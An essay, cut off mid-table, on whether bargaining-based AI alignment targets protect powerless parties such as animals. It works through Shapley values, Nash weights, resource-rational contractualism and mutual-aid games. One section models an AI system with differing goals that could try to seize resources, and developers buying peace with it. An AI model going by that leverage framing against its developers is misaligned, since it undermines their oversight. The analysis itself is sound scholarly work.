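Suppose that nobody gets anything while the talks go on, and that A or B could choose to fight instead. A and B alone would split the 100 units equally, since 50 is more than either could get by fighting. If C had a trustee with a working veto, A would need at least 40 to stay, so A would get 40 and B and C would get 30 each. C gets more than twice as much as in the earlier calculation because A's strength has less effect on the split. But if A and B can leave together, C again gets nothing.

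### C as a null player

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how to divide it. It has a standard term for someone in C's position. Write *v* for the number of units that a group can secure without anyone else's help:

| Group | Units it can secure |
|---|---|
| A alone | 40 |
| B alone | 20 |
| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 100 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 20 |
| All three | 100 |

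Adding C to a group never changes the group's value, which makes C a *null player*. In any core allocation, A and B together must get at least 100, which is the whole stock, so C gets zero. A can get anything from 40 to 80, and B gets the rest.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, picks out a single division. It gives each player the average amount that their arrival adds when the players arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. A adds 40 units if it arrives before B and 80 if it arrives after, so it gets 60. B adds 20 if it arrives before A and 60 if it arrives after, so it gets 40. C adds nothing in any order and gets nothing.

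This is the exclusion deal again, reached by a different route, but it isn't independent evidence that C has no claim, because Shapley's theorem assumes the answer for C. The Shapley value is the only rule that hands out exactly the total, treats interchangeable players alike, combines games consistently, and gives null players nothing. The last condition is the contribution requirement in mathematical form. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) point out in *Null player neutrality in TU-games* that this condition is a contestable moral principle, and that it would justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

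Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition, *null player neutrality*. Suppose that A and B start a further enterprise to which C adds nothing. C's payoff may change, but the change may depend only on how much the enterprise yields in total, and not on what A or B could have produced separately. They prove that this condition and Shapley's other three allow exactly the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division:

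*α* × equal division + (1 − *α*) × Shapley value.

In the example, C gets 33.3 times *α*. Setting *α* to 0.4 gives A 49.3 units, B 37.3 and C 13.3. C gets as much as it does with the trustee who starts from zero, but A now gives up 10.7 units and B only 2.7, whereas the trustee took 6.7 from each. A loses more than B because equal division narrows the gap between them as well as helping C. A would accept this until *α* reached 0.75, where the result is 40, 35 and 25, but would rather fight beyond that point. So the most this method can give C without provoking A is 25 units, compared with 40 if A and B keep bargaining over the rest.

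The four conditions don't determine *α*. They even allow it to be negative, in which case C would owe units it doesn't have. Someone has to choose *α* on other grounds, as with the height of a floor.

The *solidarity value*, an alternative that Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues mention, doesn't require choosing such a number. Proposed by Nowak and Radzik in 1994, it replaces each player's own contribution to a group with the average contribution of the group's members, so C benefits whenever its partners are productive. Of the 100 units, it gives about 43.9 to A, 35.6 to B and 20.6 to C. All three do better than in a fight, though A and B would still prefer the exclusion deal.

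### How power becomes a weight

Engineers might not want an AI system to simulate a negotiation every time it acts. It would be simpler to give it one quantity to maximise, such as a weighted sum of everybody's welfare. Any Nash solution can take this form, and the parties' fallbacks affect the weights.

A party with welfare *u* under an agreement and *d* without one gains *u* − *d*. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, log(*u*_A − *d*_A) + log(*u*_B − *d*_B). A small increase in A's welfare raises this sum at a rate of 1/(*u*_A − *d*_A), and likewise for B. If the parties can also mix agreements, for instance by lottery, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of their welfare, with each party's weight fixed at the value of 1/(*u* − *d*) at that solution.

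Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, states that for two parties, the Nash solution is the only efficient outcome for which some set of weights makes the weighted gains equal and their sum as large as possible. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), traces this connection to Shapley's 1969 work. The bargain determines the weights, so nobody has to decide beforehand how much each party matters.

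The 100 units illustrate this poorly. A and B both gain 20 in the exclusion deal, so their weights are equal, but every complete division between them has the same sum. Equal weights would therefore be compatible with giving A nothing.

A curved frontier makes the effect visible. Suppose the best available agreements satisfy *u*_A² + *u*_B² = 1, so that each further improvement for one party costs the other more. If both would have zero without an agreement, they each get about 0.707 and their weights are equal. Now let A's fallback rise to 0.6 and leave B's at zero. The quantity to maximise is

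(*u*_A − 0.6) × √(1 − *u*_A²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2*u*_A² − 0.6*u*_A − 1 = 0, so *u*_A is about 0.873 and *u*_B about 0.488. A gains 0.273 and B gains 0.488. Each weight is one divided by the corresponding gain, which gives about 3.67 for A and 2.05 for B, a ratio of 1.79 to 1.

An AI system that maximises 1.79 times A's welfare plus B's welfare will therefore choose the outcome of the bargain. A counts for more because of the threat of a fight, even though that threat is not in the system's instructions. The number 1.79 has meaning only relative to the scales on which we measure welfare, but those scales stayed the same when A's fallback rose, so the change from equal weights to 1.79 is entirely due to A's power.

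C's weight in this sum is zero. If we give C a trustee who starts from zero, and extend the frontier to *u*_A² + *u*_B² + *u*_C² = 1, the solution is about 0.811 for A and 0.414 each for B and C. The weights are 1.96, 1 and 1. C now counts as much as B, which is a large improvement, but A still counts almost twice as much as either, so a trustee doesn't make the aggregation impartial.

Weights can also fail to protect the powerful. Critch proves that a policy for a shared AI system is efficient if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of what the parties expect to get, each judging by its own beliefs. But a policy that serves one nation and ignores the other is also efficient, so Critch warns that weights alone don't guarantee each party its fallback. Where the frontier is flat, even the right weights may not single out the right agreement, as with the division into equal thirds.

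Critch's other main result is that if the parties disagree about how the world works, an efficient system has to shift priority over time towards whichever party better predicts what the system observes. So if C's trustee made worse forecasts than A, C's weight would shrink relative to A's.

### Four tests for a design

These calculations suggest four questions to ask of any proposed target.

1. Does each bargainer do better than in a fight?
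2. Does each bargainer do at least as well as in the exclusion deal?
3. If a party's fallback improves, does the result move in its favour?
4. If the parties swapped names, would the rule stay the same?

The fourth question is about the rule rather than the result. If A and B exchanged fallbacks, a rule that passes would just swap their shares.

| | Better than a fight? | As good as exclusion? | Does power move the result? | Same rule if names swap? |
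|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion deal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee with a disagreement value of 0 | Yes | No | Yes, for all three | Yes |
| Reserved share of 13.3 | Yes | No | Yes, between A and B | If everyone has the same minimum |
| Floor of 20 | Yes | No | Yes, between A and B | If everyone has the same floor |
| Trustee credited with 20 | Yes | No | Yes, for all three | If everyone gets at least the same credit |
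| Equal thirds | Not for A | No | No | Yes |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats the first test as essential to a compromise, since a rational party would otherwise decline to take part. It also shows that maximizing the sum of welfare can easily fail this test. In one example, two players each get zero if they act alone, while another outcome gives one of them 3 and the other −1. Even after a standard adjustment puts their welfare on a common scale, the second outcome has the largest sum, so maximizing it leaves one player worse off than with no compromise.

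No design that gives C anything can pass the second test here, because the exclusion deal already gives A and B all 100 units.

Van Damme and Lang report that the answer to the third question is yes under all the major bargaining solutions, at least when everyone knows the fallbacks. For C, the answer depends on the kind of protection. When A's fallback rises from 40 to 50, C loses 3.3 units if a trustee bargains for it from a fallback of zero, but loses nothing if it has a guaranteed floor of 20. With the floor, power still affects how A and B divide the rest, but not what C gets.

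*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists the fourth test as a condition called anonymity. It is not a test of impartiality, though it is easily mistaken for one. The exclusion deal passes because the rule would treat A just as badly if A were powerless. A floor reserved for C by name fails, but "nobody gets fewer than 20 units" passes, even though both give 50, 30 and 20.

Impartial aggregation requires a "no" to the third question and a "yes" to the fourth. Equal thirds is the only one of these designs that gives both answers, and A would rather fight than accept it. But if a fight would leave A with 30 units instead of 40, A would accept a third too.

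## Which current AI proposals does the objection reach?

The objection applies only to a proposal that both protects powerless parties and justifies the whole target by mutual advantage. To tell whether a proposal does both, we need to know who bargains, what happens if they fail to agree, how the calculation includes powerless parties, and how the designers justify the result.

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a moral theory, largely regardless of who disagrees about what. A compromise solution starts from the disagreement and seeks a settlement between the parties. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence of what is morally true. A bargained target is a compromise solution, and the critic suspects that its designers must borrow from a moral solution whenever they want to protect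 C.

### A bargain with no protections

The simplest case is Critch's, in which two nations bargain to avoid an arms race. The objection doesn't apply to it because Critch adds no protection for anyone else.

Critch also gives a reason against adding protections. If bargaining over a shared system is difficult or complicated, the parties are more likely to give up and act alone. A trustee for animals would complicate the bargaining a good deal, since the nations would have to agree on who appoints it and how much it may ask for.

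If the trustee raises the chance of a breakdown from 10% to 20%, A's expected result in the 100-unit example falls from 58 units to 50.7. A loses 6 units by sharing with C and 1.3 through the extra risk of a fight.

### Moral views as bargainers

Lloyd wants a target that responds to moral disagreement among stakeholders, so the bargaining is between their moral views. One rival design simulates a "moral parliament" whose members represent those views and vote. Another has the AI system maximise *socially expected choiceworthiness*, which is roughly an option's average score across the views, weighted by each view's support. Lloyd objects that both designs can miss attractive compromises.

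Suppose 80 of 100 stakeholders hold one view and 20 hold another. Each group scores the options out of ten and gives zero to reaching no agreement.

| | Score by the majority's view | Score by the minority's view | Weighted average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Minority's favourite | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 | 49 |

The majority's favourite wins a simple vote, and it also has the highest average. Only the Nash product selects the compromise.

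C can benefit from this kind of bargain without taking part in it. If the 20 people in the minority think that animals matter, the compromise might ban the cruellest kinds of farming. Step 2 of the objection, that protecting C brings the bargainers nothing, is then false, because the minority wanted the ban and gave something up for it. The ban results from the bargain itself, so it needs no separate justification.

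But C is protected only through its sympathisers, so its share depends on how strong they are. Suppose B's moral view requires it to pass half its units to C, and B values those units as much as the ones it keeps. In the original example B gets 40, so C gets 20. If a fight would leave A with 50 and B with 10, B gets only 30, so C gets 15.

B can also trade C's interests away. Someone who cares about both animals and religious schools might accept more factory farming in return for a concession on schools. A trustee who acts only for C has no reason to make that trade.

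The objection can still apply to the choice of stakeholders. The result is an ordinary bargain if the designers include only people who could obstruct the system, but if they include everyone whose moral view deserves consideration, they have made a moral decision before the bargaining starts.

The choice of disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail, raises the same issue. Designers could assume that each group would do whatever it can on its own, which favours the strong, or that a lottery would give each view an equal chance to decide, which makes military strength irrelevant. Lloyd's worry about AI systems that serve only a subset of society seems to fit the lottery better, but A would want to know why it should bargain as though it had no army.

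### Everyone affected by a decision

Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate the agreement that the parties to a decision would reach. A full negotiation takes time and computing power, so the system may follow a rule or use stored weights when those are good enough. They define a contract by mutual advantage, but their formula multiplies the gains of all *N* "affected agents", measured from a "non-cooperative baseline". These agents can include those with no power over the decision.

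How a farmer runs his farm affects his hens, but a hen has no real outside option. Levine and colleagues never mention animals or people not yet born, so it is unclear whether they would count her as an agent. If they would, the formula in effect gives her a trustee and the objection applies; otherwise, she is excluded.

The number of affected agents also matters a great deal. Suppose A and B have their usual fallbacks of 40 and 20, and every powerless party has a trustee who starts from zero. Everyone who counts gets an equal part of the 40 units that peace saves:

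| Powerless parties counted | A | B | Each powerless party | All powerless parties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | | 0 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 44 | 24 | 4 | 32 |
| 98 | 40.4 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

A flock of 98 hens gets 39.2 units if each hen counts separately but 13.3 if the flock counts as one agent. A and B would prefer to count no hens, so the designers can't use A and B's self-interest to determine which number is right.

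One seat among many can give its holder very little protection. Suppose a flock has one seat, a million consumers have one each, and cheaper chicken would increase each consumer's gain by 0.1%. Together, the consumers' increases would multiply the Nash product by 1.001 to the power of a million, or about 10 to the power of 434. The product would therefore be higher with cheaper chicken even if the flock's gain fell to a minute fraction.

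The formula also depends on the baseline from which gains and losses are measured. Taken literally, it could give a good score to an arrangement that harms two parties, because two losses multiply to a positive number. We should therefore read it as covering only arrangements in which nobody loses. The hen can then veto anything worse than her baseline. If that baseline is the cage in which the farmer would keep her anyway, a slightly larger cage counts as a gain, but if it is being left alone in decent conditions, the cage itself is a loss and she can veto it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, accept that one can stipulate this baseline, or disagreement point, but for a hen that would amount to stipulating what she is owed.

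Levine and colleagues' test stories implicitly settle this question for humans. In one, a rich stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace a flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The neighbour is on holiday and Hank can't reach her. The intended answer is that Hank may accept, because the neighbour would agree in return for some of the money. If Hank refuses, nothing changes, so the neighbour starts the imagined bargain with an intact garden.

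However, Hank could physically take the million and keep all of it. The neighbour can bargain only because she owns the flowers. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore prior assumptions about rights, but the story's baseline already includes her property right, and a hen has no such right.

Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents, half of them hard and half easy. In the hard ones, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. The models gave nearly perfect answers when told to simulate a bargain. But the researchers counted an answer as correct if it served mutual benefit, so the result mainly shows that models can work out what absent colleagues would agree to. It isn't evidence that the method protects anyone who could never have bargained.

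### From a bargain to equal weights

When negotiation would take too many resources, the system may instead add up everybody's welfare using stored weights. Levine and colleagues suggest that "a reasonable default might be to weight everyone's welfare equally", although designers could choose other weights to suit a system's function. If "everyone" includes C, equal weighting is impartial aggregation.

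They present equal weights as an approximation to a bargain, but the approximation can be poor. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, the psychological theory behind the AI proposal, Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Equal weights give the second person all ten, for a total of $20. The Nash solution gives them five each, worth $5 and $10. The paper uses the example to show that rational bargainers would often refuse to maximise the total, since here the first person would get nothing.

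Unequal power makes the approximation worse. On the curved frontier used earlier, where A had a fallback of 0.6 and B had zero, the bargain gave A about 0.873 and B 0.488. Equal weights give them 0.707 each, so A does worse than in the bargain but still better than its fallback. If C joins them on the extended frontier, equal weights give all three about 0.577, which is less than A's fallback.

Levine and colleagues could reply that A would not walk away over one small decision if the same weights served it well across thousands of others. They also suggest that the parties could bargain over the weights themselves. That would restore mutual advantage, but A would then use its strength to get a larger weight. If the designers insist on equal weights where power is unequal, they have replaced the bargain with an impartial rule.

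The proposal also includes something like a constraint. Levine and colleagues hold that an AI agent should not be able to harm others severely or permanently, whatever its user wants. They would work out the details by estimating what the relevant stakeholders would accept. If C is one of those stakeholders, someone needs to explain why C would accept the terms, and the gains to A and B don't explain that.

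A stored rule against cruelty might protect C in routine cases, but the system may drop that rule when C most needs it. One of the prompts tells the model to follow simple rules in standard or low-stakes cases and to simulate a bargain when a situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. If the model leaves animals off its list of stakeholders in that bargain, C loses its protection.

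Levine and colleagues aren't committed to mutual advantage, however. They also allow for Scanlon's test and other aims, such as aggregate benefit, and they say that much of their account would still hold if the aim changed. The objection therefore applies to the version they formalised, not to the general idea of approximating a moral calculation with one that takes fewer resources.

### A theory of moral psychology as a target

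The parent theory describes how people make moral judgments, and Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete. They describe a worker who accepts very low pay and poor conditions because she has no better option. Applied straightforwardly, their view implies that there is nothing wrong with this, but they concede that many people think there is. They also doubt that agreement explains why parents care for their children, asking, "who has less 'bargaining power' than an infant?"

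They suggest that some concern for outsiders might be a by-product of bargaining. A shopkeeper might treat a passing traveller as politely as a regular customer because he has generalised from his usual situation. This is reasonable as psychology, but if an AI system were designed this way, its kindness to the traveller would be an error that a more accurate system would correct.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the theory with a set of commentaries in 2026. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that Levine, Chater and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgments their theory can't easily explain, including judgments about animals and future generations. If Lloyd is right, an AI system that approximated the bargain would depart from ordinary morality in exactly the cases that involve the powerless. Lloyd also thinks Levine,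 Chater and colleagues overstate how much rival theories fail to explain.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that Levine, Chater and colleagues' theory conflates contractarianism with contractualism. They think that explaining moral judgments in asymmetric interactions requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Levine, Chater and colleagues do combine the two traditions, and say so in a note. Combining them may be harmless in psychology, but it puts Nash's formula, which rewards power, under the same name as theories designed to prevent power from deciding what people get.

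Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a comprehensive theory would also have to address whether existing distributions of resources and power are just. They add that people are bad at simulating negotiations because they overestimate how fair their own position is. If someone makes a proposal on that basis, the other party is likely to reject it, which gives the proposer a reason to reconsider. C can't reject anything, so mistakes about what C would accept may never be noticed.

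In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues welcome the commentaries for helping to clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise the theory in response.

Gabriel and Franklin, who also worked on the AI proposal, wrote the commentary closest to AI design. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, they suggest that a modified version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for alignment. That version would no longer be justified by mutual advantage, so the critic couldn't accuse the designers of hiding an ethical theory.

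In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) base alignment on fair and impartial agreement. They suggest it may be enough for everyone to end up better off than in a fair initial bargaining position. On one natural reading, a fair position gives A, B and C the same fallback. The Nash solution then gives each of them a third, which A would reject because it could get more by fighting.

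### If nobody agrees, everyone dies

A would have a reason to accept equal thirds if fighting were fatal. Suppose that unless people agree on a safe AI system, somebody will build a dangerous one that kills everybody. A bargain among all living people could use that outcome as its disagreement point. A billionaire and an infant would then have the same fallback, and equal thirds would be much better for A than no agreement.

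The exclusion deal remains a problem because A and B could still launch the system together and take 50 units each. A launch doesn't need the support of an infant, or of most adults, so the designers can't justify giving everyone alive at the time a seat by saying that a launch needs their support. If the infant has a seat anyway, the reason is presumably moral, and the objection applies to that seat.

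It also matters whether the disagreement point is accurate. If A could build a safe system alone, its real fallback is much better than death, and the designers are using a fiction to help the weak. If nobody can survive without a joint system, the fallbacks really are equal, and the designers don't need a moral argument for treating them that way.

Giving every living person a veto is also a problem because one of eight billion people may sincerely believe that extinction is better than any world containing suffering. No agreement can then improve on the disagreement point for everyone, so the designers have to leave that person out or discount their view. Nash's formula includes no rule for deciding whom they may leave out.

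Being better off than dead is also a low standard. If millions of people want one person humiliated, their many small gains could outweigh nearly all of his, as the consumers' gains outweighed the flock's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution should protect him better, because it gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain.

Animals and future people take no part in this bargain. They get whatever living people want them to have, and living people could agree to let later generations take part in later decisions. But suppose a tenth of each generation refuses to give up any power, while everyone else hands theirs to the next generation. Those who refuse, and whoever inherits from them, hold 10% of the power at first, then 19%, then 27%, and eventually nearly all of it. To prevent this, the first bargain would have to limit how long anyone can keep their share.

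### Sharing with an AI system

The other party to a bargain might be an AI system whose goals differ from ours. Its developers might share resources with it because they value its wellbeing or because they fear what it would do otherwise.

Suppose the developers and the AI system are dividing 100 units. If the system tried to seize all of them, it would have a 20% chance of succeeding, a 10% chance of destroying everything, and a 70% chance of being stopped, in which case the developers would keep all 100. A fight therefore gives the system an expected 20 units and the developers 70. If both care only about the expected number of units, the Nash solution splits the remaining ten equally.

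| Chance the AI system wins | Chance everything is destroyed | AI system gets | Developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 25 | 75 |
| 5% | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 0% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |

Better security lets the developers concede less to the system. In the third row, the system can't win, but it still gets five units because it could do damage. In the last row, it can neither win nor do damage, so it is in the same position as C. The developers no longer have reason to fear it, so it gets only what they choose to give it for its own sake.

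This arrangement avoids the objection as long as the developers keep their two reasons separate. They can say that they make one payment to secure peace and the other because they think the system is owed it, without pretending that the first justifies the second.

They still have to decide how the payments combine. Suppose they think the system is owed ten units whether or not it is dangerous. If the ten units are a minimum, the first row doesn't change, because the system already gets 25 there. If they set the ten units aside and bargain over the other 90, the system ends up with 30 and the developers with 70, the same 70 the developers could have expected from a fight.

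## Can self-interest alone give the powerful a reason to protect the powerless?

According to step 2 of the objection, A and B give something up by protecting C and gain nothing. If that were false, A and B could protect C out of self-interest, and the designers would need no moral premise.

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, attributes the difficulty entirely to the contribution requirement, which excludes anyone who contributes nothing. He argues that a society based on mutual advantage can do without this rule, and gives an example in which even members who can't contribute get a share.

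### A game in which anyone may become helpless

The example is a game that the same people play over and over without knowing which round will be the last. Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019). Each round goes as follows.

1. Chance makes some people active and others inactive. Some of the active people become *providers* and the rest become *active recipients*. Inactive people are *passive recipients*.
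2. Each provider produces a good and meets one recipient. The pairs change from round to round.
3. An active recipient can accept the portion that the provider offers or reject it. Rejecting it destroys the whole good, so neither of them gets anything.
4. A passive recipient can do nothing, and the provider decides how much to hand over.

Active recipients can bargain because they can destroy the good, much as B can bargain because B can fight. Passive recipients are in C's position, although most people are in it only until their luck changes.

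The threat of later punishment by other people stops a provider from keeping everything when the recipient is passive. People are *innocent* if, as providers, they have always offered half to innocent people, and *guilty* if they have ever offered an innocent person less. Providers give guilty people nothing, and active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider, even a generous one. People who are always passive never make an offer, so they can't become guilty, and the rule entitles them to half.

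To see why people might want this rule, imagine 100 people, ten of whom are passive in every round. The other 90 take the remaining roles by chance. In each round 50 of them provide, 24 are active recipients and 16 are passive. Suppose the satisfaction people get from a portion of the good is the square root of that portion, so the whole good is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.707.

| What providers do | Average per round for each of the 90 | For each of the ten |
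|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.556 | 0 |
| Share half with active recipients only | 0.666 | 0 |
| Share half with every recipient | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A provider who gives up half the good loses only 0.293 in value, while the recipient gains 0.707. The 90 are sometimes passive themselves, so on average they gain by sharing with passive recipients. If the second half of the good were worth as much as the first, they would lose on average by sharing.

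A provider who keeps the whole good from a passive recipient gains 0.293 once. After that, nobody shares with this person, and active recipients destroy whatever he or she produces. The provider then benefits only in rounds spent providing for passive recipients, and the average falls to 0.289, which is 0.418 less than before. So anyone who expects to play even one more round would lose more than they gain by cheating. This makes equal sharing an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by breaking the rule while everyone else keeps it. The threat depends on active recipients rejecting a guilty provider's offers, which means giving up their own portion.

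### What the 0.2929 threshold measures

Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky person who meets a passive recipient every time they provide, and so gives something up whenever they share. Eriksson reports that this person still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under one of sharing only with active recipients, provided that they are passive themselves more than 29.29% of the time.

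The square-root assumption reproduces this figure. Suppose that the person is passive for a fraction *q* of the time and provides for the rest. Sharing with everyone costs them 0.293 whenever they provide and gives them 0.707 whenever they are passive. They come out ahead if

*q* × 0.7071 > (1 − *q*) × 0.2929,

which is true when *q* is above 0.2929.

This threshold applies to an especially unlucky provider. In the community of 100, each of the 90 is passive in only about 18% of rounds, and all of them still gain from the rule because they also meet active recipients. The threshold shows that people who contribute very different amounts can have a selfish reason to accept the same rule, a result that goes beyond older theories that assumed everyone was roughly alike.

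But the threshold measures how often the giver is helpless. Eriksson points out that the Vulnerability Objection concerns cases where someone else is helpless nearly all the time. That person obviously benefits from the rule, but the threshold doesn't show whether the others benefit from including them.

### Leaving out only the permanently helpless

In the example, self-interest gives the 90 no reason to protect the ten who are always passive. The 90 could share with everyone except those ten. They would keep all their insurance against being passive themselves and stop giving to people who will never give anything back. Each of the 90 would then average 0.740 instead of 0.707, and the ten would get nothing.

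Eriksson's main reply to Vanderschraaf is that the table makes sharing with everyone look attractive because it leaves out the best option for the people who choose the rule. They could enforce that option with the same labels, by deciding that a provider who refuses to share with someone permanently passive isn't guilty. Eriksson observes that the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour among self-interested people. So the existence of an equilibrium in which everyone shares doesn't explain why they would set up that system of punishment instead of the one that would benefit them more.

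Vanderschraaf says he has shown only that rational, self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they *will*. Eriksson thinks this concedes too much. In a theory of mutual advantage, people are supposed to accept rules because they benefit from them, and here they would benefit more from another rule.

Eriksson's argument assumes that providers can tell who is permanently passive. If they couldn't, they would have to share with all passive recipients or with none, and in her example they would share with all. She thinks it is usually easy to tell. But she suggests that our ancestors may have evolved a general habit of sharing because keeping track of who could never repay them wasn't worth the effort. That might explain why people have generous intuitions today, but a powerful AI system could probably keep track easily. Hens don't even need to be tracked, since everybody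 knows that a hen will never be a provider.

Eriksson considers several versions of the idea that people who look permanently helpless contribute after all, and she finds some truth in most of them. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a town with ramps, and Stephen Hawking contributed a great deal to physics. Rehabilitation can also turn some people into contributors. But self-interested people will pay for ramps and rehabilitation only if they get back more than they spend, and some people will remain unable to contribute much in any area. She is more critical of the suggestion that vulnerable people contribute by loving those who provide for them. A theory of justice would be strange if it let people starve because they aren't especially affectionate or because their providers are people whom "no sane person would ever love".

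Dropping the contribution requirement therefore needs a reason, and Eriksson argues that the reason is moral. Vanderschraaf replaces the requirement with a weaker one, that people must contribute *if they can*, which excludes only those who refuse to take part. The principle is attractive, but providers who follow it must ignore the fact that they are worse off when the permanently passive are included. Eriksson adds that Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for building moral assumptions into the starting point of a bargain but does the same himself. In the game, the moral premise is in the definition of guilt.

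Vanderschraaf's own conclusion gives her some support. He thinks that without the contribution requirement, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures, and that the real danger for his theory is being too inclusive. But something else must then determine who is included. He has since argued that a community would probably admit only humans, because that is the boundary everybody notices. If so, hens would be excluded because of where people happen to draw the line.

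### Sick pay among workmates

Sugden reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler game, which he based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick to work, his workmates collected money for him.

In Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, one worker chosen at random falls sick in each period, and everyone else decides whether to contribute. A contribution helps the sick worker much more than it hurts the giver. All workers start in *good standing*, and the others contribute only if the sick worker is in good standing. A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing, but regains it by making the next one. As long as the game is likely to continue, each worker does best to contribute when everyone else does. Losing good standing is a milder punishment than Vanderschraaf's, under which a single bad offer makes a person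 permanently guilty.

Sugden then adds a few people who fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute. The revised rule treats them as always in good standing. If there aren't too many of them, this rule is an equilibrium too, and everyone who can contribute still does better than with no collections.

Suppose one of eleven workmates falls sick each week and the others each contribute to help, except for one who never can. Each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient. If the ten who can contribute also help the eleventh when he is sick, each of them gains 1.55 a week on average. If they exclude him, each gains 1.64. For the ten, including him is better than having no scheme but worse than excluding him, just as reserving ten units for C was for A and B.

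Sugden considers it self-evident that the relationship between those who can contribute and those who can't is not mutually advantageous. To show why, he imagines a practice of mutual aid growing out of tacit agreements between pairs of people. Two farmers who each need help with the harvest have a reason to make such an agreement, but a farmer has no reason to make one with someone who could never help him.

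Even so, he thinks the rule could easily come to cover people who can't contribute. Workers used to thinking "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" need only a small step to add "if they can". Or they might think it inhumane to run such a valuable scheme and turn away workmates who, through no fault of their own, can't contribute. Once they adopt the inclusive rule, self-interest gives them a reason to follow it, because anyone who refuses to help a vulnerable workmate loses good standing and risks getting no help when sick.

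Self-interest can therefore sustain a protection that it would not have created, which is useful to designers. If many nations shared an AI system and all penalised any member that mistreated animals, each would have a selfish reason not to, whatever it thought of animals.

With only two bargainers, the protection is much more fragile. In an equilibrium, neither party can gain by breaking the rule alone, but A and B could abandon it together. Two governments could quickly agree on a new rule that excluded the vulnerable, which a thousand workers might find hard to do.

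### How much should we demand?

Critics said that the theory of justice as mutual advantage couldn't protect vulnerable people, and Vanderschraaf described a case in which it does. The critics now want more, so a defender of the theory might accuse them of continually raising the standard. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) clears this up by separating three objections.

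The *impossibility* objection is that a theory of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable. One possible case is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf's game is such a case. The *no-guarantee* objection is that whether the theory protects them depends on the circumstances. Van Schoelandt concedes this, so defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The *improbability* objection is that the theory probably won't protect them. To answer it, we would need to know which conditions make the theory more or less likely to include the vulnerable.

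The philosopher Jeppe von Platz raises something like the no-guarantee objection. In his view, the critics' claim was always that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, in *all* relevant situations. A game in which players show concern for the vulnerable in some situations doesn't address that claim.

It would be unfair to demand that mutual advantage guarantee good behaviour by the powerful, since no theory of justice can do that. But an impartial theory can at least give C a claim that holds even when nobody honours it. Under mutual advantage, C's claim would disappear as soon as protecting C stopped being useful to the others, and von Platz is right to count this against mutual advantage as a theory of justice. Van Schoelandt notes that vulnerable people could receive the benefits of justice by accident, or because the strong owe it to one another to provide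 them. Some critics would still object that the vulnerable had no claim of their own.

The improbability objection is more useful to someone designing an AI system, because it concerns what the bargainers are likely to agree to. It is also the closest of the three objections to step 2, which is the claim that protecting C isn't in A and B's interest, not that protecting a powerless party could never be in the interest of the powerful.

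The answer depends on the kind of powerlessness. Everyone is helpless while asleep, and Van Schoelandt thinks mutual advantage easily explains why justice still covers sleepers. Mutual advantage can also explain protecting the sick and the old, since most people expect to need that help themselves. Bargainers have the strongest reason to protect others when they don't know whether they will end up in the same position.

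### Two great powers that don't know who will win

Bargainers over AI might face this kind of uncertainty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China both expect one of them to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to take almost all future resources, but neither knows which. Each could therefore become nearly powerless, and the paper considers whether they should agree in advance to share those resources.

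In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Their satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of their resources, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A power that wins with probability *p* therefore has an expected satisfaction of 4*p* without a deal. The guaranteed quantity of resources that would satisfy it equally well is

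10^(4*p*).

If the odds are even, both powers would value a gamble between 10,000 units and 1 unit the same as getting only 100 units for certain. They would therefore much rather have a guaranteed 5,000 units than take the gamble.

| Chance that the stronger power wins | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
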